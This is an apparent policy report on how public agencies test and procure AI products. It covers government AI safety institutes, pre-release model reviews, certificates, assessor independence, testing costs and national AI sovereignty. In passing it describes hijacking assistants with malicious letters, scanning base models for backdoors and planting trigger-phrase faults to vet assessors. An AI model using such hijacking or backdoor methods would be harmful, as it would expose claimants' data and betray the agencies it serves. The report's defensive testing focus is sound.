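| Private assessor | Varies widely | Whatever the client and supplier agree | Depends on who chooses and pays | A fee for each job | Usually weeks |
| Supplier | Knows its own part best | Full access to its own part | Lowest | Low at first, and the buyer pays through the price | Fastest |

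A shared body saves the most money when many agencies use the same base model. Suppose testing a base model costs $50,000 and testing each finished product costs another $25,000 (both prices are invented). If 40 agencies each paid for both, they would spend $3 million. If one body tested the base model for everyone, the total would be $1.05 million. Agencies can't share the product tests, because a hijacking test of the benefits assistant reveals little about a tax office's chatbot.

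### What the public institutes do

UK AISI is the best funded of the national institutes described here. It receives £66 million a year, has more than 100 technical staff and gets priority use of public supercomputers. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is just under two years of the institute's current funding, but the announcement does not specify the period it covers.

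UK AISI mainly studies the risks of the most advanced models, such as their ability to help with cyberattacks. It has no regulatory powers, so it needs developers' consent to test models before release. It doesn't offer product testing to agencies, but it publishes its research. An agency's own testers could also use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations.

The American counterpart is CAISSI, formerly CAISI. Two published comparisons of its budget with the UK institute's differ, but both are roughly right. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives CAISSI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan, and estimates that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. NIST's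 *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million and 93 positions for 2026, but these cover all of NIST's AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that NIST asked Congress to raise the centre's own funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027.

CAISI has no regulatory powers, and no law makes it permanent. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Few of its results are now public. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments. Its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, but by November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

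The centre's independence is also in doubt. It has no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. For a buyer in another country or a US state, the loss of published results matters more than who manages the staff.

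CAISI's work is also mainly about national security, though it has begun to help public buyers. In March 2026 it started working with GSA on methods for evaluating AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). NIST separately launched a platform in July that grades models in selected areas on test data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

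The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require developers to hand over documents and give it access to a model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer. It uses these powers to enforce the AI Act, so a town can't order a test from it. Enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies*. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on policy and law.

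Smaller countries have mostly set up institutes for research and guidance. Japan placed its institute inside an existing technology agency in February 2024, and later published guides that a buyer's testers can follow to evaluate and attack AI systems. Canada launched its institute that November with C$50 million over five years. Singapore has come closer to testing what agencies buy. In a 2025 pilot, its AI Verify Foundation paired specialist testing firms with organisations already using generative AI, and the firms tested the finished applications.

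| Body | Funding | Power over developers | What a public buyer can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in 2026 | None | Published research and free testing software |
| CAISSI (US) | About $10 million a year, plus a loan | None | Older model assessments; methods developed with GSA |
| European AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand access and impose fines | Documents that developers must give to firms building on their models |
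| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | None | Published research |
| Japan's institute | Part of a larger agency's budget | None | Guides to evaluation and attack testing |

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary review before release:

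1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability passes a certain threshold.
2. Officials test the model with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, consults other officials and decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
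4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order does not authorise officials to require a licence.

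The administration finished the detailed framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a report that the framework covers only US developers' most advanced products. If so, it would exclude open-weight models from abroad and integrators' fine-tuned copies of them.

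De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable but wants the government to publish the threshold that determines which models qualify. She cites export controls on encryption as a precedent, since the government published the relevant key lengths but kept its methods secret. Semafor is less worried. It argues that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe and that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it has reason to keep private. De Mooy's proposal seems compatible with that aim, since a developer could know the threshold without seeing the test questions.

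Developers have few safeguards under the order. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's answers and leaves little room to challenge a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside government can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but these centres already work for the Defense Department.

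The review gives a public buyer very little assurance. A model becomes "covered" because it is good at hacking, and the government doesn't certify that it is safe. A supplier that advertises the label is therefore describing the model's hacking ability. The benchmark doesn't establish who trained the model or whether a malicious letter can hijack it. TechTarget sensibly advises buyers to ask whether a vendor takes part, but not to treat participation as approval.

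Reviews can also interrupt access to models. De Mooy reports that Anthropic's leading models were shut down for 19 days under an export-control order, and that soon afterward the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted for two weeks. An agency whose product depends on a leading model has another reason to keep a tested alternative.

Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed, outside the order, to let CAISI test models before release by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. UK AISI also has early-access agreements. Transformer found that the documents published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI.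 CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

All of these agreements depend on developers' cooperation, at least formally, but TechTarget questions whether companies bidding for federal contracts will feel free to refuse the order's reviews.

### What certificates cover

A supplier is more likely to offer a certificate than the results of a government test. FedRAMP approval, for example, covers a cloud service's controls, such as encryption, staff access and the speed of security updates. Independent assessors check the controls, and a government agency decides whether to authorise the service. The approval is useful evidence about the servers that hold the agency's data, but not about the model.

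TechTarget lists several other documents that buyers can request. Most concern the supplier's organisation.

| Document | What the assessor examines | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorisation | Security controls of a cloud service | Training data, backdoors, hijacking, model substitution |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether a company's controls worked over a period | The model's behaviour |
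| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How a company manages information security | The model's behaviour |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages AI, including responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether any particular model is secure |
| Attack-testing report | How one version behaved under the attacks tried | Other attacks and later versions |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still help the benefits agency. It suggests that the integrator has someone responsible for AI risks and a procedure for reviewing changes, so notices are more likely to arrive on time. The agency should check the certificate's scope, because a company can certify one division and sell a product made by another.

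Accreditation, in which an outside body checks the assessor's competence, exists for some of this work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. There is no established equivalent for people who look for backdoors in models or try to hijack agents, so almost any security firm can offer an "AI audit". A draft US bill described by Transformer would license independent organisations to audit leading developers. These developers would have to hire one, but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

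Until a licence for assessors exists, an agency can test a firm before hiring it. It could ask the integrator to prepare a copy of the assistant with two or three known faults, such as a trigger phrase that reveals another claimant's details, and see how many the firm finds. A firm that misses an easily reached fault shouldn't get the contract. The test takes a few extra days, so neighbouring agencies could run it once and share the result.

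### When the supplier pays the assessor

An assessor that depends on a supplier for its next job has a reason to avoid awkward findings. Even if the assessor reports honestly, the supplier can narrow the scope, give too little time or publish only the favourable parts. For most AI products that agencies buy, safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says this is entirely true of AI safety claims in general, which is too strong given the work of the public institutes.

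In September 2026, leading US developers signed a White House accord promising to commission independent external assessments and set up board committees to receive the reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The committees could help by making someone senior answerable for ignored findings. But the companies commission the assessments themselves, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

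Defence contracting offers some evidence on self-assessment. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes how the Pentagon at first let suppliers declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they weren't meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. The sample was small, but these were relatively simple controls that a company could easily check for itself.

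The Pentagon then proposed outside checks for most suppliers, but suppliers and agencies objected to the burden. Its revised plan cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085 by focusing on those that handle sensitive information. Schoemaker recommends the same approach for AI, with audits only for higher-risk systems and the government making the final decision.

Private firms can also help build government tests. Scale AI, which builds evaluations, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, and that Scale kept the questions private and ran them on about 30 models. This arrangement lets the government use skills it lacks. Scale also serves private clients, so the government should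 check how the company grades its own customers.

For an ordinary purchase, the buyer should choose the assessor and receive the full report directly, even if the supplier pays. The fee should be the same whatever the result. A group of agencies could go further by collecting a fixed fee from every bidder and assigning assessors from a common list.

### What testing costs

Few prices for AI evaluations are public, but Schoemaker cites Pentagon estimates for cybersecurity of about $14,300 a year for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment with certification. These estimates exclude the cost of fixing any problems found. If one contract had to cover the whole $22,700 difference, it would take up about 11% of a $200,000 contract but only about 1% of a $2 million one, so the burden would be greatest for small integrators.

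Government evaluations of leading models probably cost much more. If CAISI spent $10 million a year for two years and all of it went to its first 40 evaluations, each would have cost about $500,000. CAISI also did research and wrote guidance, so it presumably spent less than that per evaluation. The estimate leaves out computing and staff time that developers and other agencies may have contributed.

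The test requests are cheap, so most of the benefits agency's costs are for skilled people. The table uses an invented rate of $1,500 a day for an outside specialist.

| Task | Best tester | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test for changes | Agency technician | Set-up time; less than a dollar a year in requests |
| Accuracy of 300 summaries | Caseworkers | 15 hours |
| Rank test every three months | Agency technician, with help at first | A machine that can run the reference model |
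| Backdoor scan of the base model | Shared government body, if one offers it | Specialist time, shared by every agency that uses the model |
| Comparison of the integrator's weights with the base model | Private assessor chosen by the agency | Two days, or $3,000 |
| New hijacking attacks | Private assessor chosen by the agency | Two people for five days, or $15,000 |

The integrator should run the hijacking tests first, so that it can fix simple faults before the agency pays anyone to find them. If the agency can afford only one outside test, it should choose the hijacking test, because anyone can send the agency a malicious letter.

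## The case for and against national investment in AI security capability

The benefits agency can pay for a hijacking test of its own assistant but not for a deep study of the base model. It could also do little if a foreign government cut off a model it depended on. National programmes try to fill both gaps, usually in the name of "AI sovereignty". *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for strategies that help a country make its own decisions about AI, even if it doesn't produce everything at home.

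People debating sovereignty often conflate three different investments. A government can build the ability to test AI by hiring specialists and giving them computers and test material. It can pay for secure hosting, so that agencies run models in data centres under its own laws. Or it can fund domestic developers to train their own models.

| Investment | Problems it helps with | Problems that remain |
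|---|---|---|
| Ability to test AI | Buyers can't judge security alone; many need the same test; some tests need secret information | A foreign government can still cut off the model |
| Secure domestic hosting | Foreign companies or authorities may get at the data | The model may have a backdoor; a closed model still needs its developer's consent |
| Domestically built models | A foreign supplier can withdraw; foreign models may suit local languages and law poorly | The model may be weaker, and needs the same security tests |

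An argument for one kind of investment is often a poor argument for another. For example, the risk of losing access to an American model is a reason to have a fallback, but a testing laboratory wouldn't provide one.

### One test for many buyers

Suppose 200 agencies use products built on the same base model. If each buys its own £50,000 evaluation, they spend £10 million. If a national body evaluates the base model once for £2 million, and each agency spends £10,000 on checks of its own product, the total is £4 million. At these invented prices, a shared evaluation saves money whenever more than 50 agencies use the model.

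The saving shrinks as the agencies' uses diverge, because more of them still need the full £50,000 evaluation of their own product.

| Situation | Separate evaluations | Shared evaluation and local checks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 agencies use one model for similar work | £10m | £4m | £6m |
| 100 of them still need a full evaluation | £10m | £8m | £2m |
| 150 of them still need a full evaluation | £10m | £10m | None |
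| The agencies use four different base models for similar work | £10m | £10m | None |
| Only 60 agencies would have bought an evaluation | £3m | £4m | −£1m |

The last row may be the most realistic, since few public contracts say much about security. In that case, sharing costs £1 million more but covers 140 agencies that would otherwise test nothing. The shared evaluation is also 40 times the size of a £50,000 one, so it could include work that no single agency would pay for, such as a search for backdoors.

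New releases don't change the proportions if every agency updates at the same time, because everyone has to repeat their tests. If some agencies stay on old versions, the national body has to test several versions at once, and the saving disappears when there are four.

### Why buyers and firms pay for too little testing

The usual economic argument for public funding is that the market may not supply evaluations that are worth more than they cost. Suppose a £2 million evaluation is worth £30,000 to each of 200 agencies, or £6 million in total. No agency would pay for it alone, and a private firm would struggle to sell the report 200 times because agencies could pass it on to each other.

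The agencies could instead pay £10,000 each towards a shared evaluation. That would work if someone organised it, but every agency would have a reason to wait for the others to pay. A finance ministry can avoid this problem by funding the evaluation centrally. It could hire a private assessor and publish the results, so it wouldn't need a national laboratory. The argument therefore supports public funding for testing more clearly than it supports having the government do the testing itself.

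Buyers also have trouble telling a secure product from an insecure one. If one integrator spends £40,000 protecting its assistant against malicious letters and a rival spends nothing, an agency that can't see the difference will probably choose the cheaper bid. The first firm then has little reason to keep spending. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the House of Commons business committee found a related problem among AI developers, which set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee wants a regulator that can require independent verification, and it thinks Britain could build an export industry in AI assurance.

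Liability is an alternative to state testing. If suppliers had to pay for the harm their products caused, they would have a reason to secure them even if the state didn't test them. But this works only if the buyer discovers the fault and can trace it to the supplier. An agency might never learn that someone had used a malicious letter to extract another claimant's details.

Some tests need information that only governments hold, such as the methods of a hostile intelligence service. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, says that UK AISI works with the national security community. In the United States, a House report on Chinese models calls for a stronger federal ability to assess foreign models, according to Yeni Şafak. But a town can't read secret results, and a supplier can't correct mistakes in them. A national body could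 still publish which version has a problem and which uses to avoid. For most ordinary products, including the benefits assistant, public attack methods are a more pressing concern than secret ones.

### When a government cuts off a model

On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company believed was a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer instead of separating users by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

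Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reported that the restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overlapped with the one on Fable 5 and lasted 12 days, until the US Commerce Department cleared the model on 9 July.

British MPs treated the episode as a warning. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* says the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes similar advice to MPs the same week. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop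 held five days after the order and reports that the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch".

These events support having a backup supplier more than they support building a national model. American customers lost access too, so having the developer in their own country didn't protect them, although selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Anthropic's other models kept working. An agency that had already tested one of them, or a model from another developer, could have switched to it. An agency running downloaded weights would have been unaffected.

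Hosting a closed model domestically would probably have made little difference. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites a report that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the US. A copy in a British data centre would presumably have come under the same ban on foreign users. Domestic hosting protects continuity of service mainly when the agency holds open weights under a licence the developer can't revoke.

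An older model is a less satisfactory fallback for cyber defence because the newest ones are much better at finding software flaws. A country without them may take longer to repair its systems than an attacker takes to break in. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that the French developer Mistral began talks with European banks about a model similar to Mythos after Anthropic denied EU regulators access to it. Those talks were possible because the EU has a developer able to offer a substitute, whereas Britain has no major AI developer of its own.

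### Whether skill earns access

UK AISI's early record supports the hope that a competent institute will see models before release. In April 2026, it published tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, according to Farrell's *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Of the cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted in eight other European countries, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it couldn't test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

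In September, UK AISI's technical skill did not guarantee it early access to new models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of pre-release tests. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until US officials had reviewed them. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. UK AISI's director pointed out that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

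In October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident this would continue, but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Others got access through diplomacy. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 after the EU lobbied for it, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Semafor reports that three Japanese banks got Mythos after the US treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Competence helps, but it is only one way to get access, and the US government can override it. A testing body is easier to justify by the work it can do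 without permission, such as testing open-weight models and the finished products that agencies buy.

Farrell proposes combining British expertise with the EU's power to enforce rules. The Commons business committee wants British law to guarantee access. Such a law can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it may not cover models offered only in the United States. A developer could also leave a small market rather than comply, but it would be much less willing to leave the EU.

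The British government's answer has been to seek leverage by making the country indispensable in a few parts of the AI industry, as Liz Kendall argued when announcing plans as technology secretary in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, replied in July that leverage "may not be sufficient". One reason for doubt, according to the Stanford memo, is that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before companies find another source. The memo also finds it unclear what leverage a country without scarce resources or a large market would have.

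Before the June order, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* that countries should specialise and offer developers their expertise in return for guaranteed long-term access. Even a developer that promises not to withdraw a model can't guarantee that its government will never intervene.

### Building a national model

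Britain is putting almost £500 million into a sovereign AI unit, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the country's independent science advisers want the government to explore a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services. They also recommend keeping access to the leading foreign models.

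Other governments have different reasons for building models. Tanner and colleagues report that Singapore developed SEA-LION partly to avoid an American West Coast bias, and that Taiwan developed TAIDE partly as a counterweight to Chinese models. Such a model could be useful to an agency whose claimants write in a language that the leading models handle badly. These arguments concern the quality of the service, but they don't show that a domestic model would be more secure.

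A public model could have a security advantage because the government that built it could publish the training data and code, letting auditors examine what commercial developers keep secret. But auditors anywhere can study a fully open model, so several countries could rely on one instead of each building its own.

Cost is the usual objection. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts US private investment in AI at close to $286 billion in 2025 and argues that scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change much. Britain's £500 million is about 0.2% of the US figure, at $1.30 to the pound. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises leaders not to try to own every model and data centre, and to prioritise access to frontier models.

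Tanner and colleagues go further, calling complete self-sufficiency infeasible for almost any country because AI depends on chips, minerals, energy, data and skills from many places. They warn that national systems could become underused or perform worse than foreign ones. Brookings, which published their analysis, takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose services sovereign projects might replace. It says donors don't influence its findings. Regardless of who funds the research, a British model trained and run on American chips would still depend on US export policy.

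Supporters of national models can reply that public services rarely need the best model. The Stanford memo distinguishes tasks for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need a frontier model. Summarising letters is probably in the first group. For such tasks, however, fine-tuning an existing open-weight model is usually much cheaper than training a new one, and the agency can keep the weights.

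The House report found that the US lacks open-weight models that match Chinese ones on price and performance. A government that bars Chinese models therefore has fewer good options. This is a reason for allied countries to fund an alternative together, but a much weaker reason for each to fund its own. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) asks whether Britain's £2 billion of AI investment will produce sovereignty or only "managed dependence". Well-managed dependence may be enough for a buyer of ordinary office tools, provided the buyer can change supplier.

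### Objections to a national testing body

AI security specialists are scarce, so a national body may take them from hospitals, universities or domestic companies. Farrell reports that UK AISI offers technical experts twice the normal civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending. The European AI Office renews its technology specialists' contracts yearly, for at most six years, which makes it harder for the office to compete for staff. The Commons business committee, which praises UK AISI, acknowledges that the institute's work depends on attracting talent.

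A shared team should still need fewer specialists than separate ones. If 200 agencies would otherwise hire one specialist each, a central team of 30 could do much of their common work. This holds only if the team works on what agencies buy. UK AISI mainly studies the most advanced models, so expanding it wouldn't automatically help a benefits office.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 when ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September. Staff skills, software and test cases last longer, although testers have to keep adding new attacks. A government should therefore budget for salaries and repeat tests every year, because a laboratory that receives a large one-off grant could end up with good equipment but outdated results.

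An official seal could do harm if it led agencies to stop testing. The British institute said in its early days that it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?*. That policy is sensible, but small buyers still need information they can act on. A national body could publish its results with the exact version it tested, the date, the attacks it tried and the number that succeeded, and list the checks each buyer still has to do. It could also withdraw the results automatically when the developer changes the model.

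Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (Society for Computers & Law, 2024) reports that the committee warned of a growing risk of capture by large technology firms. An institute that relies on voluntary access has a particular reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they might respond to a harsh report by withholding their next model. The American centre's halted publications suggest that political pressure is also a danger.

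The business committee would have UK AISI supply technical evidence, ministers decide which risks to accept, and a new regulator enforce the limits. This separation would let the institute's staff report a fault without having to decide whether to ban the product. They would still depend on developers for access unless the law guaranteed it. Publishing all results on a fixed schedule would help, because outsiders would notice if one were missing.

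### When security money becomes protectionism

One proposal is to reserve a rising share of Britain's non-defence public AI spending for British-owned companies based in Britain. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the idea in a report on digital government, according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2026).

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is concerned about dependence on a few American suppliers. In *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, it urges the government to use a 2027 break clause in Palantir's contract for a health service data platform, and then build a replacement or find a British provider. Lock-in is a security problem because an agency that can't leave a supplier can't credibly threaten to leave when its product fails a test.

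But a British supplier can lock in its customers too. Contract terms that let the agency export its data and prompts deal with this whoever owns the supplier. Reserving contracts for British-owned companies may also force an agency to buy a product that did worse in its hijacking tests.

Tanner and colleagues suggest distinguishing industrial strategy from protectionism by asking whether a measure builds domestic capacity while keeping markets open to competition, or discriminates against foreign firms to promote national champions. By this standard, a testing body that applies the same tests to every bidder counts as industrial strategy. Reserving a share of contracts for domestic firms is mostly protectionist, though a government could defend it for a few systems that it must be able to run during a dispute with an ally.

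### Sharing the work between countries

Allied governments that each test the same model duplicate some work, but a second test can catch flaws the first missed. If a thorough evaluation has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, two independent evaluations have a 9% chance of both missing it. If the teams use the same methods, they will miss similar flaws, and the second test will add much less. Countries that test jointly should therefore agree on what to report but let each team choose some of its own attacks. The British and American institutes have already published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, so this cooperation is practical even while the two governments argue over access.

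Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the others' test results instead of repeating the tests. Governments already do this for products such as firewalls under the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme, though generally only up to a limited depth of testing. AI test results are harder to transfer because they depend more on how and where an agency uses the product.

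| Another country's result | Can a buyer reuse it? | What the buyer should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature check | Yes | It has the same file |
| Backdoor scan | Mostly | Nobody has fine-tuned or quantized the model since |
| Test for political bias | Partly | The testers used the buyer's languages and subjects |
| Hijacking test of the base model | Partly | The attacks suit the buyer's documents |
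| Hijacking test of a finished product | Rarely | The tools, filters and system prompt are the same |
| Check for model substitution | No | The buyer has to test its own service |

Recognition works best when governments share test records as well as pass-or-fail results. Countries may accept different levels of risk, and the records let each apply its own limit. The House report also recommends common standards with allies. Without agreed formats, a buyer would have to work out whether two tests measured the same thing.

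Small countries could make shared testing affordable by pooling purchases. If 20 agencies in one country each spend £50,000 evaluating a model, the total is £1 million, which is less than the £2 million cost of a shared evaluation. If five such countries split the cost of one shared evaluation and £1 million of local checks, each would pay £600,000. Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap* reports similar advice for smaller economies to specialise, pool regional capacity or find partners.

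A group of buyers can also demand better contract terms than any member could get alone. According to the Stanford memo, the EU's technology-sovereignty efforts follow this logic, as do proposals for a "third stack", a set of AI technologies independent of the US and China. The memo warns that the countries involved would have to agree on purchasing standards, and that the US might offer some of them separate deals to break up the group. Members may also disagree over whose companies get the contracts. Jointly buying tests and audit rights is easier than jointly buying everything, because each country can still choose its own products.

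A country that joins any of these arrangements needs someone who can judge whether the others' results are good. A team of 12 specialists would cost £2.5 million a year, assuming a full cost of £150,000 each and £700,000 for computing and other expenses. That is about 4% of UK AISI's annual funding. The team could repeat a sample of other institutes' tests. If another country reports that 8% of attacks succeeded, for example, rerunning 300 randomly chosen attacks would normally estimate the true rate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to expose a serious error.

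The team could also test models in the national language and help agencies with checks that nobody abroad can do for them, such as checks for model substitution. It would be too small to examine every new release, so it would have to concentrate on the models that the country's agencies use most, which it could identify from their AI-BOMs.
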